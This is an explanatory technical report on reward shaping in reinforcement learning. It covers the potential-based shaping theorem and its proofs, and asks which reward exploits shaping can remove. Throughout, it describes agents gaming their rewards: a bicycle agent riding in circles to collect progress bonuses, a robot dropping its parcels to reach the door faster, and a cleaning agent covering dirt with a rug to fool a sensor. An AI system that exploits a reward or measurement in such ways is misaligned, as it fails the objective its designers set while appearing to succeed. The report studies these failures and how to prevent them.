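# Which reward exploits reward shaping can remove and which it cannot

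## What are reward shaping and reward exploits?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In reward shaping, the designer adds extra rewards to the task, usually for signs of progress, so that the program learns faster. The idea comes from animal training. *Shaping*, a lecture from a Brown University course (Parr, 2024), gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. If the owner gives a treat only when the dog completes the whole task, the dog may never earn one. So the owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

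Extra rewards can backfire, because a program may find a way to collect them without doing the task. A reward exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward while failing at what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by April 2020, and in *Specification gaming* (2020) they name badly designed shaping as one of several causes. Ng, Harada and Russell had already worked out, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged, and had traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses outside that class. According to Parr, everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. But Gupta, Zhai and colleagues write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that practitioners rarely use the safe class and mostly rely on hand-made bonuses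 that may be biased.

### A small navigation task

Researchers usually model a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner, called the agent, is in some state, chooses an action, and moves to a new state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each new state and depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. The model also includes a rule for where the agent starts.

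A teaching example from the University of Queensland uses a grid four cells wide and three cells high, with a wall in one cell, a goal worth +1, and a trap worth −1 just below the goal. The states are the cells, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Suppose moves always succeed, bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, entering the goal or the trap ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

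A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be random, in which case it gives each action a probability. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and an optimal policy maximizes J. The shortest route from the bottom-left corner to the goal takes five moves. Only the fifth move gives a reward, so the route's return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

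The same sum works from any cell. The optimal value V\*(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and acts as well as possible from there. For this grid the values are:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | goal |
| y = 1 | 0.73 | wall | 0.90 | trap |
| y = 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the equation

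Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P gives their probabilities, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In the cell (1, 2), two steps left of the goal, moving right has the value 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90. Moving left has the value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, and bumping into a wall, which wastes a step, has 0.81. An agent that had all these numbers would only need to take the action with the highest one in each cell.

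### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

The agent does not have the numbers at the start and must estimate them from experience. One standard method, Q-learning, begins with every estimate at zero and corrects an estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is a learning rate, say 0.1. As long as the agent reaches neither the goal nor the trap, every term in the bracket is zero and nothing changes. When it first reaches the goal, a single estimate moves: the value of stepping right from the neighbouring cell rises to 0.1. If the agent takes the same route in the next episode, the estimate one cell further back rises to 0.009. Information about the goal creeps backwards one cell per success, and it reaches the starting corner no sooner than the fifth.

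Five successes take little time on a grid of this size, but on larger tasks even one is hard to get. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, points out that an agent without any reward signal cannot update its policy, so it acts at random until it happens to find a reward. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a corridor of twenty steps, where each step offers two moves and the wrong one sends the agent back to the beginning, random choices reach the end about once in a million attempts. Better exploration methods need fewer attempts, but Gupta and colleagues note that in the worst case even the best general-purpose method must visit every state at least once.

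A late reward also makes it hard to tell which of an agent's earlier actions helped to earn it. This is called the credit assignment problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the video game Pokémon Red, where an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it gets a significant reward, such as a badge for defeating a gym leader. Walking out of a town into a forest earns nothing at the time, though the badge depends on it.

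Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measured the delay with a "reward horizon", which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it receives accurate feedback. When the horizon is one, the reward for a single step is enough to pick the right action, but when it is as long as the whole task, accurate feedback comes only at the end. They constructed a simple learning algorithm and proved that the experience it needs grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. On this account, a good shaping reward works by shortening the horizon.

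### What a shaping term adds

Shaping leaves the states, actions and transitions alone and replaces the reward R with

R′ = R + F,

where F, the shaping term, is the bonus for a step. The University of Queensland example computes F from the agent's distance to the goal. In the cell (1, 2) it comes to 0.12 for moving right, −0.06 for bumping into a wall and −0.24 for moving left. After one Q-learning update for each action, the estimates stand at 0.012, −0.006 and −0.024. The agent now leans towards the goal although it has never been there. On a bigger grid, 15 cells by 12, the same bonus made the early training episodes shorter.

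A shaping bonus gives the agent knowledge that the designer already has. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is at one end, an example from Gupta and colleagues. Without a hint, the agent has to explore nearly the whole maze, but a suitable shaping term lets it rule out the wrong half. Gupta and colleagues think this reduction in exploration is a likely reason practitioners so often prefer shaping to general exploration methods, even though the general methods have stronger theory behind them.

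### Where an exploit can lie

Reward shaping involves three things that designers can easily confuse. The true objective is what they want to happen, whether or not any number measures it. The task reward R defines the training task before shaping, and it may measure the true objective badly. Designers add the shaping term F only to speed up learning. For a robot that should carry parcels to a door, the true objective is that the parcels arrive undamaged, the task reward might be one point for each arrival at the door, and F might be a fraction of a point for each step toward the door.

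An exploit can come from the added bonus, as when the robot moves back and forth in the corridor, collecting the bonus on each forward step and never reaching the door. It can also come from the task reward. If the robot earns the point just for reaching the door, it drops its parcels at once because it travels faster empty. A third kind comes from the environment or the measurement, as when the robot presses a photograph of the door against its own camera and the arrival detector awards the point. This kind also includes exploits of simulator bugs and of mistakes by a human judge.

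We can locate an exploit by first imagining that the bonus is removed. If the behaviour is no longer rewarded, the fault was in the bonus. If it is still rewarded, we can then imagine that the simulator has no bugs and the sensors can't be fooled. Behaviour that is rewarded even under those conditions exploits the task reward.

It is not always clear whether an exploit comes from the shaping bonus or the task reward. In an example from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish creates more rubbish to collect. Devidze retells it as a reason to want designed rewards that keep the optimal policy unchanged. If the task reward is for clean floors and the designers added the reward for collecting as a bonus, the littering exploits the bonus. But if the reward for collecting is itself the task reward, littering was already the best policy before any shaping.

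Fooled sensors are also hard to classify. The agent trains on whatever the sensor reports, so a fooled sensor looks the same in the mathematics as a badly written task reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make a similar point about reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. They call the usual line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state records its effects. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed objectives and flawed environments, but acknowledge that one case fits both. In it, agents playing hide-and-seek ran away without limit, and the researchers changed both the reward and the environment to stop them. The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair, since rewriting a reward function does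 not fix a bug in a physics simulator.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂ for the same environment, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under each. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

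A switch from π to π′ then raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. (A workshop version of the same work, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, has "gameable" for "hackable".)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward (a measurable stand-in for the true one) is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2. Ignoring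 differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as one point is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

The definition concerns what could happen. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about which policies training passes through, and they stress that a hackable pair of rewards is far from guaranteeing hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an agent in training would rarely find. Unhackability is therefore very demanding. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, they prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all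 policies the same value. For finite sets of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that avoids both of these cases, subject to a small condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found missing from the original theorem. If each policy is represented as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state, the vectors must not all lie on one line.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what people observe in practice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition depends on the result of optimisation, while hackability is a property of the two rewards before any training. The earlier definition is therefore more convenient for asking what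 a change of reward can and cannot do.

A shaping bonus F can introduce a new exploit if R and R + F are hackable, because some policy then gains shaped reward by doing worse at the task. The task reward R can itself be exploited, with or without a bonus, if R and the true objective are hackable. This assumes that the true objective can be written as a reward function, which some scholars doubt. In a faulty simulator, the rewards may be correct but the transitions wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the corresponding definition for this case, in which two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

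Ng and colleagues identified a class of bonuses equal to the discounted change in potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state. This report examines what a well-formed bonus of this kind can do about exploits in the bonus itself, in the task reward, and in the environment or the measurement.

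## Why does a bonus for progress make an agent go in circles, and how does a potential stop it?

The best-known failure of reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned a bonus for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The two researchers wrote that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Toryn Klassen's 2016 talk on the paper by Ng and colleagues).

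Parr tells the story with a bonus for balancing, which an agent could also collect without ever heading for the goal. In the original account, the bonus is for progress towards the goal. That failure is more instructive because progress was what the designers wanted.

An agent can collect more bonus by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose it earns one point for each metre by which its bicycle gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when the bicycle moves away. The goal is D metres from the start, and the agent rides in a circle centred on the start, with a radius r smaller than D. During each lap, its distance to the goal falls from D + r to D − r and rises again, so it earns 2r points. A lap is 2πr metres long, so the agent earns about 0.32 points per metre, roughly a third of what it would earn by riding straight at the goal. But the straight ride ends after D metres, while the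 circling can continue indefinitely. After about 3.1D metres of circling, the agent has earned as much bonus as it would from the whole trip to the goal.

According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this failure motivated the 1999 theorem.

### A loop with three states

Klassen illustrates the problem with a small loop of states, and three states are enough to show it. The agent moves from A to B, then from B to C. At C it can return to A or go on to the goal, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 100, so the last step gives 99. For now, γ is 1, so later rewards are not discounted. The direct route earns −1 − 1 + 99 = 97, and every extra lap lowers the total by 3.

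Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the steps from A to B and from B to C, since both lead towards the goal. A lap now earns 3 points. The direct route earns 103, but an agent that first goes round once earns 106, and one that goes round twice earns 109. However many laps it has done, the agent earns more by doing another before it leaves.

The agent gains by going in circles because the step from C to A undoes all the progress without a penalty. A potential adds that penalty. The designer gives each state a number, Φ, and the bonus for a step is the change in that number. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6, the two forward steps still earn 3 each, but the step back to A earns −6. The goal has potential 0, so the final step also earns −6.

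| | Task reward | With the bonus of 3 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to goal | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| One lap | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Direct route | 97 | 103 | 97 |

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes the analogy between this potential and potential in physics. A hiker who returns to camp has descended as far as they climbed, whichever path they took. In the same way, an agent that returns to A has lost as much potential as it gained.

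When γ is below 1, the bonus must include it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 0.9 and the same potentials, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, the step from B to C earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, and either step out of C costs 6. Discounted back to the start of the lap, these come to 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would have left a profit of 3 + 2.7 − 4.86 = 0.84 on every lap. The returns from A at γ = 0.9 are:

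| | Task reward | With the bonus of 3 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 78.29 | 83.99 | 78.29 |
| One lap, then the goal | 54.36 | 64.22 | 54.36 |
| Laps for ever | −10.00 | 11.03 | −10.00 |

The potential again leaves every return unchanged. In the middle column, however, the careless bonus no longer does any harm. A lap delays the 100 points by three steps, and at γ = 0.9 that delay reduces the return by far more than the lap adds. As γ rises, the delay matters less. At γ = 0.99 the two plans have almost equal returns, and at 0.995 endless laps return about 201, compared with 102 for the direct route. A designer could therefore test such a bonus with one discount factor, see nothing wrong, and run into the exploit with another.

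### The theorem and its proofs

Ng and colleagues call a bonus F potential-based if some function Φ of the state, the potential, gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every step. They prove that if F is potential-based, the shaped reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the task reward R, for any transition probabilities and any R. This result requires a potential that stays fixed, has bounded values and is zero wherever an episode ends. They also prove that if F is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward R for which optimizing R + F leads the agent to a policy that is not optimal for R.

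One proof of the first half adds up the bonuses along a path. Over T steps from s₀ to s_T, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this telescoping, after the way the sections of a telescope slide into one another. Only the two ends remain:

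γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the path never ends, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends, the term is zero because the potential of the final state is zero. The shaped return of the path is therefore G − Φ(s₀), where G is its original return. This holds for every path, even if the policy or the environment is random. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the same policies remain optimal.

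The other proof works on single decisions. It starts from the equation for the optimal action values of the original task,

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket. The maximum runs over the next actions a′, and Φ(s′) is the same for all of them, so one copy can move inside the maximum:

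Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the equation that defines the optimal action values of the shaped task. For γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be those values. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same number, Φ(s), and the action that had the highest value still has it.

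In the three-state loop, for example, with γ = 0.9 and no shaping, going from C to the goal is worth 99 and going back to A is worth 69.46. Adding the potential lowers both values by 6, to 93 and 63.46, so the gap between them is still 29.54.

*Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of online notes, gives a third proof for tasks with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step. The notes also point out that the same shift applies to every policy, so a policy that falls two points short of the best in the original task also falls two points short in the shaped one. This matters because training seldom finds an exactly optimal policy.

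Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so R and R + F rank all policies identically. The pair is therefore unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, meaning that an agent can't gain shaped reward by doing worse on the task reward.

The first half of the theorem has a forerunner in operations research. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. Porteus's *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* considers ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve, and shows that two standard numerical methods, Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel iteration, are special cases. Ng and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents and added the second half of the theorem.

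### A lap may still earn a bonus

A single step in a cycle can earn a positive bonus, as the step from A to B does, but the theorem rules out any gain in total return from looping. Bahrpeyma thus corrects some accounts of the theorem, which state that an agent earns no shaping reward by going round a cycle.

With discounting, even a complete lap can earn something. Take potentials equal to minus the number of steps to the goal, a natural choice for a designer: Φ(A) = −3, Φ(B) = −2, Φ(C) = −1, and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the steps from A to B and from B to C earn 1.2 and 1.1, the step back to A costs 1.7, and the step to the goal earns 1. One lap from A collects

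1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.81 × 1.7 = 0.813.

So the agent gains bonus points on every lap. But every plan that starts in A collects the same total bonus of 3 points, which is −Φ(A). Going straight to the goal collects 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3, one lap followed by the direct route collects 0.813 + 0.729 × 3 = 3, and endless laps collect 0.813 / (1 − 0.729) = 3. The plans differ only in when the bonus arrives, so the task reward alone determines which is best. Under the task reward, each lap takes three steps and delays the goal.

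Someone watching the bonuses during training might therefore see a circling agent collect them lap after lap and suspect that the potential encourages circling. To tell whether it does, they would have to compare the agent's total bonus with what it would have collected by doing something else.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

The second half of the theorem is easier to misread. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which uses a potential to speed up automatic feature selection, restates it as follows. If F has no potential, there is some transition function and task reward R for which no optimal policy for the shaped task is optimal for the original one.

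The loop shows how to build a case where bonuses mislead the agent. Without discounting, the changes in a potential around any cycle add up to zero, but the bonuses in the example, 3, 3 and 0, add up to 6. Any task penalty per lap greater than 0 and less than 6 is enough to make them mislead the agent. In the example the penalty is 3, so the agent should leave, but it stays because the shaped reward gives it a net 3 per lap.

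If the bonuses around a loop add up to a negative number, the agent can make the opposite mistake and avoid a loop it should repeat. Suppose a night watchman earns 3 points for each round and 0 for going home. He should keep walking, but if the bonuses add up to −6 per round, each round loses 3 points and going home is better.

For tasks without discounting, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually ends the episode. An agent that circles forever would violate this assumption, but a small chance at each step of an accident that ends the episode is enough to satisfy it. If that chance is one in a thousand, an agent that circles under the careless bonus collects about 1,000 points on average, while one that goes straight to the goal collects about 103.

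Jenner and colleagues give a more general account. They call a bonus conservative if every endless route from a given state collects the same discounted total bonus. (An episode that ends counts as a route that stays in its final state for ever.) If a bonus is not conservative, two routes from some state might collect 5 and 3 points. If the task reward then gives 1 point more to the route with the smaller bonus, that route is the right choice, but the shaped reward still favours the other one by 1 point.

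Suppose instead that the bonus is conservative. Then it has a potential, and finding it takes one line. Let Φ(s) be minus the total that every route from s collects. A route that begins with a step from s to s′ collects the bonus for that step, followed by γ times the total from s′. So

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′),

and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A bonus thus either has a potential or pays differently for two routes from the same state, and in the second case somebody can construct a task in which the difference does harm.

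This suggests a test for an existing bonus. Jenner and colleagues look at pairs of two-step routes that share a start and an end, which they call diamonds. The test is whether both routes earn the same total bonus. On a grid, right-then-up and up-then-right form a diamond. A bonus given only for moving right along the bottom row fails, because right-then-up earns it and up-then-right does not. If the totals match on every diamond, the bonus has a potential, provided that after any two different steps from the same state, the agent can reach a common state with one more step.

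The second half of the theorem only denies other bonuses a guarantee that covers all environments. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take it to mean that every useful bonus must be potential-based. Whether the careless bonus of 3 changes the best route, for example, depends on how much the goal is worth. At γ = 0.9, it left the direct route best because the goal was worth 100. If the goal is worth 5 and nothing else changes, the direct route is still best under the task reward, at 1.34 against −10 for endless laps. With the bonus, endless laps are worth 11.03 and the direct route only 7.04.

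The theorem is about a bonus that the designer fixes without knowing the task reward R. Doubling the task reward amounts to adding a bonus F = R, which never changes the best policy even though it usually has no potential. This is not a counterexample, because the bonus is tailored to one task reward and could mislead the agent if added to a different one.

### When the designer knows the environment

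The original proof of the second half assumes that designers know nothing about the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other. On a grid, for example, the agent might jump from one corner to the opposite one. Designers usually know more than this. *Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse because of this assumption.

Jenner and colleagues therefore asked whether more bonuses become safe if the designer can rule out some transitions. They prove that for many kinds of partial knowledge, potential-based bonuses remain the only safe ones. This holds as long as the possible transitions have what they call distinguishing actions: if the agent might move from a state to either of two others, the designer can't rule out an environment in which one action leads to the first and a different action leads to the second. The condition still holds for a designer who knows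 that the environment is a grid but doesn't know where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a wider class of reward changes that are safe when the transitions are fully known. The designer picks any new value for each state, then sets the rewards so that the actions that were best achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less. The course notes *Inverse RL* also state that a larger set of changes may leave the best policy unchanged once the transitions and the task reward are given.

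A 5-point penalty on the step from C to A has no potential, since the bonuses around the cycle add up to −5. It is still safe when the goal is worth 100, because going back to A was already the worse choice at C and the penalty only makes it worse. In the watchman's task, where the agent is supposed to keep going round, the same penalty would make it stop.

To use this freedom, the designer has to know that going back to A is never the best action, which is already part of the solution. Designers often do know such things, and then a simple penalty can be a reasonable choice. Potential-based shaping is for cases where they have a hunch about which states are promising and want the agent to learn the right policy even if the hunch is wrong.

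### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one, but the proof with action values suggests that the optimal value V\* is a good choice. If Φ equals V\*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. The best action earns zero immediately and any worse action earns a negative reward, so the reward for a single step is enough to pick the best action. With the optimal values of the Queensland grid as potentials, an agent in the second cell of the top row earns 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0 for moving right, −0.09 for bumping into a wall and −0.17 for moving left.

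A designer who knew V\* would have no need of a learning agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 point, and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. From most cells, an attempt to move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 cells on average, so they estimated the value of a cell as

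Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8,

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. On a ten-by-ten grid, for instance, the start is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential of −22.5.

With this potential, a step that brings the agent closer to the goal earns a bonus of 1.25, or 0.25 after the step penalty of 1. A step in the wrong direction loses 2.25 in total. Away from the edges, an attempt to move towards the goal earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average, as it would if the estimate were exact.

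The researchers also ran the experiment with half of Φ₀, a poor estimate of the values. The agent learned faster with either potential than without shaping, and fastest with Φ₀, the better estimate. The theorem applies to both, since half of a potential is also a potential.

Another experiment had subgoals. The agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, and the state recorded which flags it already had. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, and n is the number of subgoals the agent has reached, the potential was

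Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

The formula divides the work into five equal parts and assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway through the current one. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by t/5 with each flag, so the agent gets a bonus of t/5 for each flag and none in between. These bonuses resemble the milestone rewards that designers add by instinct, but the potential determines their size and would subtract t/5 if the agent could ever lose a flag. A more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, sped up learning further.

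An agent can also get the same benefit without any bonus at all. In 2003 Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents that store their estimates in a table. One receives the potential-based bonus and starts with all estimates at zero. The other receives only the task reward, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, the second agent's estimates always exceed the first agent's by exactly Φ(s). To see why, take the correction that the first agent makes after a step,

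r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and group each potential with the estimate for its state:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The second agent makes this same correction, so the difference between the two tables never changes. In any given state, that difference is the same for every action, so the agents behave identically if they always pick the action with the highest estimate, or do so apart from an occasional random move.

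Bahrpeyma warns against extending this equivalence to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates. Where the equivalence holds, a bad potential does only limited damage because it works like a bad first guess, which the agent has to correct from experience. Parr points out that this can slow learning and waste exploration on the wrong states, but the optimal policy remains the same.

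## Can shaping remove an exploit that the task reward itself pays for?

Potential-based shaping cannot remove such an exploit. The theorem guarantees that whichever policy earns the most task reward remains optimal after shaping, even if that policy fails the true objective.

The argument rests on the equal shift that shaping causes in every policy's return, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write as

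J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

Here J′ is the expected return after shaping, and E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the starting state. Suppose the task reward is a proxy, and a policy x that exploits it has a higher expected return than an honest policy h, so J(x) > J(h). Subtracting E[Φ(s₀)] from both sides gives J′(x) > J′(h), so the exploit keeps the same advantage after shaping.

The bonus does not change how well either policy serves the true objective, so the shaped proxy and the true objective still rank x and h in opposite orders. A proxy that is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues therefore stays hackable whatever potential the designer adds.

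### A potential for carrying parcels

The robot that earns one point for reaching the door drops its parcels to get there faster. Suppose it can drop them only at the start. Dropping them takes one step and walking to the door takes three more, while carrying them there takes six. With γ = 0.9, dropping them returns 0.9³ = 0.729 and carrying them returns 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

Giving a potential of 1 to every state in which the robot holds its parcels, and 0 to all others, would not stop this, because the robot loses the same discounted total whether it drops the parcels or keeps them. If it drops them, it loses 1 point immediately. A robot that keeps them loses 0.1 on each of its first five steps, because the bonus is 0.9 × 1 − 1, and 1 on the last step, because the potential at the end of an episode must be 0. Discounted back to the start, these losses also add up to 1.

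| | Task reward | Potential for carrying | Same, but kept at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the parcels | 0.729 | −0.271 | −0.271 |
| Carry them | 0.590 | −0.410 | 0.122 |

A potential of 100 would not help either, since both policies would lose 100 points.

In the last column, the designer breaks the rule about the end of an episode and lets the robot keep its potential of 1 if it arrives with the parcels. Carrying them is now the better choice, but the theorem no longer applies. The repair works because the designer has in effect changed the task by adding a reward for delivered parcels, worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531 at the start.

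Shaping also doesn't make the exploit rarer in an agent that sometimes chooses badly. A common model of such an agent, called Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA\*), where β sets how reliably it picks the better action and A\* is the action's advantage, its value minus the value of the best action in that state. Shaping lowers both values by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same. With β = 10, the robot drops its parcels about 80% of the time with or without the potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping also leaves action probabilities unchanged for agents that earn extra reward for keeping their choices random.

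### What a repair has to change

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if a combination of three operations turns one into the other: potential-based shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if a throw lands in a basket half the time, giving 2 points for a hit and none for a miss produces the same ranking as giving 1 point for either.

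A designer who uses only these operations can produce a reward that looks very different but still has every exploit of the old one. A repair must therefore include some other change, and it must be large enough to alter which policy comes first. In the parcel example, a penalty of 0.1 for dropping the parcels leaves the policy that drops them ahead, at 0.629 against 0.590. A penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 0.529, which puts it behind.

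Potential-based shaping also leaves a proxy's distance from the true objective unchanged under the family of measures from *STARC* (2023). These measures first convert each reward function to a standard form, and two rewards have the same standard form exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the distance between two rewards is zero only when they rank all policies identically.

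No bonus can both guarantee policy invariance for every task reward and remove an exploit that the task reward favors. Jenner and colleagues showed that a bonus with this guarantee gives every policy the same total, so any bonus that can displace such an exploit can also displace the right policy in some other task. For example, the penalty of 0.2 for dropping parcels would do harm if the parcels were supposed to stay at the depot. To choose such a penalty, a designer has to know something about the true objective that the task reward leaves out.

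### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent with potential-based shaping on a deliberately flawed proxy reward. The world is a 5-by-5 grid with four units of dirt, each in its own cell, and one disposal bin. The agent is a robot that can move in four directions, vacuum, or put a rug over dirt. Vacuuming picks up a unit of dirt, or empties the robot if it is on the bin. The robot can carry only one unit at a time.

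A cheap sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered, so it reads 20 at the start and at most 24. The true reward is one point for each unit of dirt delivered to the bin. The sensor reading rises by one whether the robot covers a unit of dirt or picks it up, and delivering the dirt afterwards adds nothing to the reading.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, running each for 40 steps. One covered all the dirt and the other always took it to the bin. The final sensor reading averaged 24.0 for the first policy and 23.9 for the second, but the first delivered nothing and the second delivered an average of 3.6 units.

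The learning agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network. Its reward at each step was the change in the sensor reading plus a potential-based bonus. The potential was −0.2 times the distance to the agent's current target. When the robot was empty, the target was the nearest dirt. When it was loaded, the target was the bin and then the nearest remaining dirt. In its final run, after 500 training episodes of 40 steps each, the agent covered dirt twice, delivered nothing, and ended with a sensor reading of 23.

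The theorem leads us to expect this result. The agent never used the bin, even though the potential contained the bin's location and the right moment to go there. The experiment illustrates the general claim but is a weak test of it, since Osei reports one layout, one final run and no agent trained without the potential. Support for the general claim comes from the proof.

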